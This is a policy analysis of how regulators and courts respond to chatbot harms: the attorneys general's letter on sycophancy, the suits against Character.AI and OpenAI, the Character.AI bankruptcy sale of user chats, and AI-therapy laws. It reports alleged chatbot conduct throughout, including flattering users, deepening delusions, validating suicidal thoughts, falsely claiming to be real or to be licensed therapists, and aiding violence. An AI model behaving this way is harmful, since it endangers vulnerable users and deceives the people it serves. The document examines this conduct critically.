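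In summer 2026 the FTC also opened a separate, more forceful investigation, which could end in civil penalties. Officials confirmed on 30 September that they were examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had broken the FTC Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* followed in October. It would be a mistake to treat this investigation as enforcement of the 2025 inquiry, because the officials named no specific conduct and "safety incidents" may have little to do with children who confide in a chatbot.

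The FTC also planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models. A regulator may therefore ask for the files of an outside evaluator that has confidential access to a company's models.

### The letter on sycophancy

State officials have been more active. The 42 attorneys general who collected parents' reports in December 2025 sent their letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the companion app makers Chai AI and Nomi AI. The office of Connecticut Attorney General William Tong, one of the signatories, described the letter as a demand for more quality control and other safeguards. The attorneys general treated sycophantic and delusional replies as a defect that companies had to find and fix, and suggested that failing to do so might break state law. They wanted each company to commit to a long list of measures by 16 January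 2026, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (2025) records.

The attorneys general asked for outside audits, in which independent third parties, including academics and civil society groups, could evaluate models before release and publish their findings without needing the company's approval or fearing retaliation. They also asked companies to notify users who had received harmful sycophantic or delusional replies, much as companies notify customers of a data breach.

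None of this was binding, but the letter has practical value because its recipients can no longer claim ignorance of the risk. That would help a state that had to prove what a company knew. The first such case came within a month.

### Kentucky against Character.AI

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. It was the first case a state had brought over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

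In his *Complaint* (2026), Kentucky Attorney General Coleman argues that the company behind Character.AI sold it as harmless entertainment and called child safety a "top priority" while its chatbots encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation and drew minors into sexual role-play. Some characters called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Coleman also alleges that the company had no effective way to keep out children under 13 and no parental controls.

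Much of the evidence about what Character.AI's founders knew comes from their own interviews. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release because of unresolved safety concerns. Shazeer later said that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything, and that the plan for Character.AI was to "launch as fast as we can". He also compared the work to alchemy, in which people try something and see what happens. These remarks are damaging in a case about whether the company was careful, but they don't show that any particular reply hurt a child.

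The complaint also relies on outside testers. It supports its claims about sexual conversations and self-harm with a risk assessment that Common Sense Media published in April 2025. An attorney general can use an advocacy group's findings as the basis for a lawsuit.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Coleman quotes the company's statement that "Characters are good at pretending to be real" as a marketing promise, but his footnote shows that it comes from a help page for users who worried that a real person was typing the replies. In that context, it reads more like a warning.

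The state also has company data. Kentucky's complaint, as cited in a later court filing by a coalition of states, puts the number of US accounts in Character.AI's own records at more than 21.6 million. A figure like that helps a state show how many people were exposed.

Character.AI has publicly defended itself by pointing to the steps it took in late 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It called these steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers, Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Coleman says in his complaint that a child can get around the limit with a false birthdate, and that under-18s can still use a feature called Stories, which depicts romance and violence. Nine months after he sued, the company went bankrupt. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits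 against a company, but a state can generally keep enforcing its laws, although it can't simply collect a money judgment ahead of other creditors.

### Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a coordinated suit. The eight states share outside lawyers, and their complaints share large passages of text. Because each state filed separately, nine state courts may consider many of the same claims at the same time (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

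The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving people by claiming, particularly to parents, that its products were safe when they weren't, and by calling ChatGPT generally trustworthy and reliable. The harms they cite include replies that promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, encouraged paranoia and delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. They also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, and to safeguards that users can easily get around.

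To show that the company knew, the states cite whistleblowers and others who had monitored safety inside OpenAI, what they call insufficient testing between model releases, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. In a second group of claims, the states accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks.

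Bernard and Hendrix notice how closely all this follows the states' case against Meta over teenagers and social media, which ended in a settlement in August 2026. The resemblance helps the states, because they have lawyers and arguments ready. But some of the complaints also cover bad tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of such agents. A court that has to consider all these claims may spend little time on how ChatGPT replies to a suicidal teenager.

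OpenAI can argue that "trustworthy" is general praise that courts don't treat as a factual promise, and that it has published its models' known limitations. The claims to parents are probably more dangerous for the company, because they are specific enough to compare with internal test results. So far these are allegations, and the eight October cases were only about seven weeks old at the beginning of December.

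### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states had been investigating the company since a family sued over a child's suicide in 2024, and had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The states wanted any sale to address those problems. They were especially worried that a new owner could remove the company's limits on under-18s, because those limits were voluntary.

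The dispute soon centred on users' chat logs. The company planned to sell its platform together with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. The buyer would also get each user's profile and IP address, and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The states relied on the company's privacy policy, which said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026).

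The company argued that the same policy allowed it to transfer the data. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, joined the states in asking for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on a sale. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). By 18 November the judge had ordered the appointment and the US Trustee had selected Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement, *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

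Meanwhile the company had chosen a lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day. The bidder's contract named no parent company or investors, though Character.AI later disclosed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale in late November. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), they complained that the buyer would have no duty to delete a user's data on request.

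On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Under the changed terms, the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). It would receive adults' chats so that those users could keep using their accounts. The court still had to approve the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

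The company didn't credit the states with the change, but they had spent seven weeks pressing for protection of children's data, which very likely had some effect. The exclusion still misses any 15-year-old who registered as an adult and wasn't caught by the company's age checks, so that child's chats go to the buyer. The company also didn't say in its announcement what will happen to the minors' records it withholds from the buyer. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence of how the chatbot treated them.

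The case shows that consumer protection authorities can intervene in the sale of a company without having won a judgment against it. However, the states obtained a review of privacy. Thompson's job is to advise on what the sale would mean for users' data, and she won't test how the chatbot answers a suicidal adult. The company reports 12 million current users, who spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

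### Chatbots that pose as therapists

When two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a Character.AI "therapist", it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, found the exchange in the states' October notice. A licensed therapist has a legal duty of confidentiality, with some exceptions for danger, and a licensing board can punish a breach. Users of the chatbot had only a privacy policy, and the company and the states disputed its meaning in court.

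Under licensing law, posing as a licensed professional can be an offence whether the advice given is good or bad. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists posing as licensed professionals among the things Character.AI's chatbots had done, and Pennsylvania has sued over chatbots that posed as clinicians. Such a case is fairly easy to prove, because an investigator can ask the chatbot whether it holds a licence, save the answer and check the state's register.

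Three states passed laws on AI therapy in 2025, and their rules differ considerably. Illinois passed the strictest law, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and, with the patient's consent, for some supporting tasks, but the AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions by itself. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

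Nevada focused on what companies claim. A company may not represent that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or program it to do so, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $15,000. Nevada also limits how licensed professionals use AI with patients, mostly to administrative tasks.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, and its maker faces limits on selling users' health information and on advertising during conversations. The state also offers companies a legal defence if they maintain, file and follow a written policy. The policy must cover licensed therapists' involvement in development, testing before and after launch, a way for users to report harm, and regular objective reviews of safety and effectiveness, which may include internal or external audits.

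Of the three laws, Utah's comes closest to requiring an audit, since it specifies what a company should check and gives the company a reason to keep the records. But the company can choose to do the review internally. The Illinois and Nevada laws mainly address whether a product should exist in a given form or make certain claims, so a company can obey both without testing any conversations.

All three laws may also fail to cover a general-purpose assistant that never claims to be a therapist, even when a user asks it for help with depression every evening. The Illinois exemption depends partly on what a product purports to be, much as FDA regulation depends on intended use, and Utah's law applies to chatbots that people would reasonably take for a therapy provider.

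### Italy and Replika

Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika before any American state acted against a chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company that runs Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists inadequate age verification among the grounds. The authority also found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using personal data.

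European data protection law applies widely because every chatbot that remembers a conversation processes personal data. The authority could act so early because it didn't have to find a false advertisement or an injured user. But it examined consent, transparency and age checks, and a companion app could fix all three and still tell a lonely user that nobody else understands them.

### Acting after the harm

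Consumer protection cases usually begin after someone has been injured. Character.AI launched in September 2022, and Kentucky sued more than three years later. Several states began investigating only after the 2024 lawsuit over a child's death. If a device regulator had reviewed the product in 2022, it could at least have asked how the chatbot would respond to a suicidal 14-year-old.

The FTC can act before anyone is harmed if a practice is likely to cause injury or a company has made a misleading promise. Authorities wait for harm mainly because nobody has to notify them before launching a chatbot, so they learn about most problems from families, journalists and advocacy groups.

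An investigation can also change companies' behaviour before it reaches a court. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that some companies had begun to revise their policies to prepare for an investigation. Character.AI restricted minors' conversations within weeks of the FTC's orders, but it was also facing private lawsuits, and nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more. Companies can easily reverse such changes, as the states complained in the bankruptcy.

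### Changing priorities

The FTC's attention has shifted even without a change of president. In September 2025 it issued orders asking about children and companion chatbots. In July 2026 it invited comments on a proposed policy about alleged political bias in chatbots (PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026)), and by autumn it was issuing subpoenas over safety incidents. Announcing the 2025 orders, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called both protecting children online and fostering innovation top priorities, but a future chairman could weigh them differently.

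Congress can also restrain the FTC. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the plan as turning the FTC into a "national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers in 1980. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls this history as a precedent for AI. The 1980 law stopped the FTC from basing rules on children's advertising on unfairness, the theory it would need against a chatbot whose maker promises nothing.

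State enforcement depends less on any one election. The letter on sycophancy and the objections in the bankruptcy came from bipartisan coalitions, and a case can continue in one state after another state's attorney general loses interest. However, nine courts could reach different conclusions about the same ChatGPT replies, and operators would have to work out which state's rule to follow. This inconsistency is a serious drawback for audits, because auditors need criteria that stay the same long enough to compare one year's results with the next.

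### Clinical judgement

An FTC lawyer can tell whether an advertisement matches a test result, but deciding whether the test was any good takes clinical knowledge. So does deciding whether a chatbot should have answered an ambiguous message from a user with psychosis by asking a question, suggesting a doctor or ending the conversation. Prosecutors can hire experts for a case, but experts who prepare evidence for one side aren't a substitute for a standing body that sets criteria in advance.

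Licensing boards include clinicians, so they could help define what a safe reply looks like. But boards are used to investigating complaints about one professional's treatment of one patient, and a chatbot may have a million conversations in a day. A board would need engineers and statisticians to find out how often a chatbot's replies are safe.

The authority's lack of expertise matters least when it is checking a promise, which is also where its powers are strongest. The lack is a serious problem in an unfairness case or a ban, because the authority must judge how much good the chatbot does.

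### What a ban takes away

Many people who use chatbots for emotional support have few alternatives, especially if they lack health insurance, and a state that bans AI therapy doesn't provide them with a therapist. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards that don't cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and expects them to create a patchwork of laws that protects children poorly.

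Bans may also push people towards worse products. Slingshot AI told users in Illinois that the law had banned apps like its own Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an obvious interest, but its point is fair, because a person in Chicago who can't use an app designed for emotional support can still open ChatGPT.

Sudden changes to a companion chatbot can themselves harm people who are attached to it. In February 2023, the month of the Italian order, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Many users described grief, and moderators of a large users' forum posted links to suicide prevention services. An authority that orders a company to switch off a companion overnight could cause some of the distress it wants to prevent.

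Defenders of the Illinois law can reply that people without a therapist are the least able to recover from bad treatment, and that no state would let an untrained person treat them just because they had nobody else. This is a good argument against letting a chatbot claim to be a therapist, but a weaker one for forbidding a carefully tested chatbot from offering the exercises, because the person may otherwise get no help or use an untested chatbot. Nobody has yet measured how many people in Illinois found a clinician after the law took effect, how many switched to a general-purpose assistant, and how many stopped looking for help.

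## The case for leaving it to the courts

An injured user or a dead user's relatives can sue a chatbot's operator without waiting for an official to act, whereas the FDA reviews devices whose makers apply and attorneys general choose which companies to pursue. People who sue can also show the court what the chatbot wrote. In the invented case of Maya, the 15-year-old whose assistant offered to finish her essay, her parents could show a jury all 140 messages, while a university laboratory could only imitate the conversation. Through discovery, they could also make the company hand over records of what its staff knew.

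Lawsuits also give operators a financial reason to prevent harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an injury times the size of the loss. Suppose a better crisis detector would cost an operator $5 million a year and prevent two injuries, for each of which a jury would award $10 million. An operator that expected to pay both awards would buy the detector, even if no regulator had thought to ask for one.

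Courts apply general rules about carelessness and defective products, so nobody has to foresee how a chatbot will go wrong. A regulator listing dangerous topics in 2023, for example, would probably have left out Stoicism. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. They say it romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers and did not end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

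A court can order a company to change its practices as well as pay damages. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a 34-year-old Californian asks for damages and an order requiring OpenAI to adopt reasonable safeguards for other users. In their suit against OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine's parents asked for age verification, parental controls and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If the court ordered those audits, OpenAI would be subject to third-party auditing without any new law.

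Judges can act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former partner, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

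### Megan Garcia and the families who sued Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and that she learned of the relationship only after his death (CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*). Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and breaches of Florida's consumer protection law.

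The defendants asked the federal court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let most of the case continue. She treated Character.AI as a product when considering Garcia's complaints about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not when considering complaints about ideas that the characters expressed.

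Character Technologies had also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' replies. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that a language model's output was speech. The title of one commentary, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), overstates the ruling, since Conway left the speech question open.

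Google and the founders stayed in the case too. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group that represented Garcia, said the court found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google substantially helped Character.AI and knew of the dangers. This could matter to other families, because a small chatbot company's backers may be able to pay a large award when the company cannot.

Three more families sued in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, over children's suicide, attempted suicide and exposure to sexual content. In one complaint, the family alleged that the makers had "slapped a safe for kids rating" on a product designed to abuse children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). No court tested the families' allegations.

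On 7 January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, the television station KEYT reported. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case after learning of the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties didn't disclose the terms.

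The settlements may have given the families money and spared them a trial, but they added nothing to Conway's May 2025 ruling on the legal questions. No jury decided whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's view of products and speech. Other judges can follow her reasoning, but they don't have to.

### Adam Raine's parents against OpenAI

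Adam Raine died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. Their lawyers, Edelson (2026), say it was the first wrongful death case against the company. The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made their son psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life.

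Much of their complaint concerns what OpenAI could have done. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but that nobody stopped the conversations. They also say the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its instructions on self-harm before Adam died.

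If these claims are true, they are very damaging. A company that flagged hundreds of a boy's messages can't easily argue that the danger was hard to detect, and it has to explain why it did nothing with the flags.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's permission for users under 18. It also said he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT. The court hasn't tested these claims either. The number of referrals is a weak defence on its own, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between.

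On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines can cite the post to support their account. It may help later plaintiffs even more, because OpenAI can hardly tell them it didn't know of the problem.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

California lets one judge manage similar lawsuits from different counties. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law requested this for eight cases against OpenAI, seven of which they had just filed. The 3 February order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together those eight cases and four later ones as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431.

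Five of the first eight lawsuits against OpenAI were wrongful death cases, concerning people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs in all eight alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT dangerously, tested it too little and failed to warn people. They blamed features such as memory, constant availability, human-like mannerisms and sycophancy for making users dependent.

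Some of the lawyers' language goes beyond the evidence. They say in their petition that chatbots like ChatGPT can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users, but the psychiatrists who have described such cases don't claim to have shown this. The lawyers also describe a complete lack of regulatory or industry oversight, although consumer protection law already applied to ChatGPT. A petition is advocacy, and listing scientific papers in it can't replace cross-examining an expert.

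OpenAI supported coordination, but Matthew Raine opposed it. The Raines had sued first and probably didn't want to wait for the other cases. The order paused all twelve cases, including theirs, until a new judge was assigned, and barred new disputes over the pleadings or discovery in the meantime.

The group has grown quickly since. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen cases could soon become 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Focal News put the number of cases at 33 on 1 December. OpenAI is the main defendant,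 and some plaintiffs have also sued Microsoft.

The rulings reported so far concern how to organise the cases. In early December, more than 15 months after the Raines sued, OpenAI and the families were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product. No trial date has been reported for any of the cases, and no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's suicide, self-harm or delusions.

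### Adults who became delusional

Adult users or their relatives filed six of the seven lawsuits of November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Some of the cases are about delusions. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Jacob Irwin, from Wisconsin, alleges that it encouraged his belief in a theory of faster-than-light travel until he needed hospital treatment for mania.

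Two more adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, sued in October 2026 over what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis. Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both are recovering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). In another San Francisco case, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

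A delusion can also endanger somebody who never used the chatbot. Police say Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate alleges ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Her heirs can sue even though she would hardly count as a user under medical device or consumer law.

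A separate federal lawsuit concerns the same deaths. OpenAI asked the federal judge to pause or dismiss it because of the state case. The judge refused, since the state case might not settle everything (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). That decision concerned which court should hear the claims, and it doesn't mean either lawsuit is likely to succeed.

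In August 2025 Reuters reported on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairment from a stroke. A flirtatious Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him that it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died after three days on life support. This account comes from his family and the chat transcript, not a court's finding. A test limited to suicidal messages would be too narrow, since this chatbot could have passed it.

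### What a family has to prove

Suppose Maya hurt herself after the conversation about her essay, and her parents sued the operator in California. They could claim that the assistant was a defective product, that the company was careless, or both.

For the first claim, plaintiffs would have to show that the assistant is a product to use strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for a defect even if it took reasonable care. If the assistant is a service, they would generally have to prove that the company was careless. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and courts have typically seen software that way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a commentary from the University of Minnesota's law school.

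In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court said that product liability law covered the book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. Judge Conway drew a similar line in Garcia's case. Maya's parents would therefore have a stronger claim over a missing crisis detector than over the offer to finish her essay.

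Next, Maya's parents would have to show a defect. California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, the product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents could say that people expect such a fluent assistant to notice a child's despair. The operator could reply that ordinary people have no settled expectations of such a new technology.

Under the second test, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits. If the family proves that the design caused the injury, the company must show that the benefits outweighed the risks. The jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. This test suits chatbots better because it focuses on particular precautions, such as a check for danger late in long chats.

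AI developers argue that traditional rules on defects fit language models badly, because nobody can say exactly why a model wrote a given reply (Austin, 2026, *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?*). This is a serious problem for a family that has to explain why a model wrote one sentence. It matters less if the family's complaint is that the operator launched a product without a safeguard it knew how to build. The family can show that nothing alerted a human after 377 flags without explaining the model's inner workings.

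Maya's parents could also claim that the company failed to warn them. They would have to identify a danger that the company knew or could have known about, and persuade the jury that a proper warning would have made a difference. A parent who read in the terms of use that chatbots can make mistakes still wouldn't know that safeguards may weaken after three hours.

#### Duty and carelessness

For the negligence claim, the parents would have to show that the operator owed Maya a duty of care and breached it. It isn't obvious that such a duty exists. In 1988 California's Supreme Court ruled that a church's pastoral counsellors, who were not licensed therapists, had no legal duty to prevent a suicidal young man's death. An operator could argue that its relationship with users is even weaker. But the church counselled people it knew and wasn't selling a product, whereas an operator designs its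 chatbot, profits from it and can change every conversation at once.

OpenAI has made related arguments in lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan the attack. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument is weaker when the person in danger is the user and says so in the chat. It would still help an operator whose user never explicitly mentioned suicide, and people in crisis often only hint at it.

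Four of the first eight coordinated cases include claims of negligence per se, under which breaking a law meant to prevent a certain kind of injury can count as carelessness. The petition cites California's criminal laws on aiding suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The obstacle is intent, because a person who aids a suicide normally means to do so and a company that releases a poorly tested chatbot usually doesn't.

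#### Causation

Causation is probably the hardest thing to prove in most of these cases. Maya's parents would have to prove that the assistant was a substantial factor in her injury, but not that it was the only cause. The chat log would contain her messages and the assistant's replies, but it couldn't establish what she would have done if the assistant had asked whether she was safe, or if she had spent the evening alone.

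Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one party for another person's suicide, which they have often treated as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They have made exceptions, for instance where the defendant's conduct caused the mental state that led to the death, or where the defendant had a duty to protect the person. This explains why OpenAI stresses that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and why Habib's lawyers stress that Mathias had no history of mental illness.

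But an earlier illness doesn't by itself clear the company. A driver who runs over a frail pedestrian can't escape liability by arguing that a healthier one would have survived. The court has to decide whether the chatbot made things worse, and a bad reply may do the most harm to someone who was already suicidal.

Delusions pose a different problem, because long chats with a chatbot might be a symptom, a cause or both. A person who is becoming manic may sleep little, develop grand theories and write to a chatbot all night because of the mania. Logs can help, since a jury can see whether the chatbot or the user first introduced an idea, and experts can compare the chats with medical records. Research on whether chatbots cause such illness in general would make either side's experts more convincing, but a jury would still have to decide whether a chatbot caused it in one particular person.

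In Wongbandue's case, the chatbot's influence is easier to see, because he set out for New York at its invitation. Meta could argue that his fall on the way to a train was an accident nobody could have predicted. A court would have to decide whether injury was a foreseeable result of inviting a confused elderly man to travel to meet someone who didn't exist.

### Free speech and the law on online platforms

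An operator may escape liability even if a family could prove all of this. Austin reports that AI companies are expected to rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. This defence looks weak for a chatbot because the operator's own system composes the replies. Plaintiffs also try to avoid it by suing over the product's design, which has had some success against social media companies.

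The First Amendment is a greater threat to lawsuits over chatbots. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a lawsuit by parents whose son had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court held that the songs were protected speech and not incitement, which requires words meant to cause imminent unlawful acts and likely to do so. If a chatbot's replies have the same protection as a song, few families could meet that standard.

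There is good reason to treat chatbots differently from Osbourne's song, because a chatbot writes to one person, who may have just described a plan to die, while Osbourne recorded the same song for everyone and knew nothing about the listener. Lawyers for a widow in the Florida State University litigation have told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). But users have a real interest in reading about death, despair and philosophy without a company cutting them off for fear of a lawsuit. A rule aimed at missing safeguards would threaten that interest less than one that made operators pay damages for dark ideas.

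### Which injuries reach a court

Thirty-three cases are very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. They are also not representative of the harm as a whole. By a partial count in Frances and Pierre (2026), at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI were known by the end of 2025. They involved six adults and four minors, and seven of those ten people had died by suicide. Lawyers prefer a severe injury with a detailed chat log. A teenager who has slowly stopped seeing friends, or a person whose eating disorder got a little worse, is unlikely to find a lawyer.

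Many families may never know they have anything to sue over. RAND found that most young people who seek emotional support from a chatbot tell nobody. Mathias Habib's father has said that in April the family never imagined ChatGPT could be so harmful to a child. According to Focal News, the family went three months without information while the Lebanese police investigated Mathias's devices, and it found American lawyers only later.

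These gaps weaken the financial incentive. In the crisis detector example, the operator would spend $5 million to save $20 million in awards. If only one injured family in ten sued and won, the expected savings would fall to $2 million, and leaving the detector out would be cheaper. Courts can correct for this with punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, but juries award them only in some cases, and no chatbot case has reached that stage.

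Supporters of lawsuits can fairly reply that a court doesn't need a representative sample to find a defect. One well-documented conversation can prove that a safeguard failed, and fixing it would protect people who never sued. But one conversation can't show how often the safeguard fails or whether a competitor's chatbot is better, so parents couldn't use a series of verdicts to compare products.

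### Time, secrecy and money

The coordinated cases are mainly about GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. A verdict would still matter to the families and could set a standard for the industry, but it would provide little information about the chatbots teenagers were using by then.

The threat of a verdict works sooner, but not reliably. The conversations in which Mathias Habib allegedly discussed suicide took place in March 2026, seven months after the Raines sued OpenAI over a similar danger. If his family's account is right, whatever OpenAI changed in the meantime wasn't enough. Nobody can count the deaths those changes prevented, so this one case can't show that lawsuits fail to deter.

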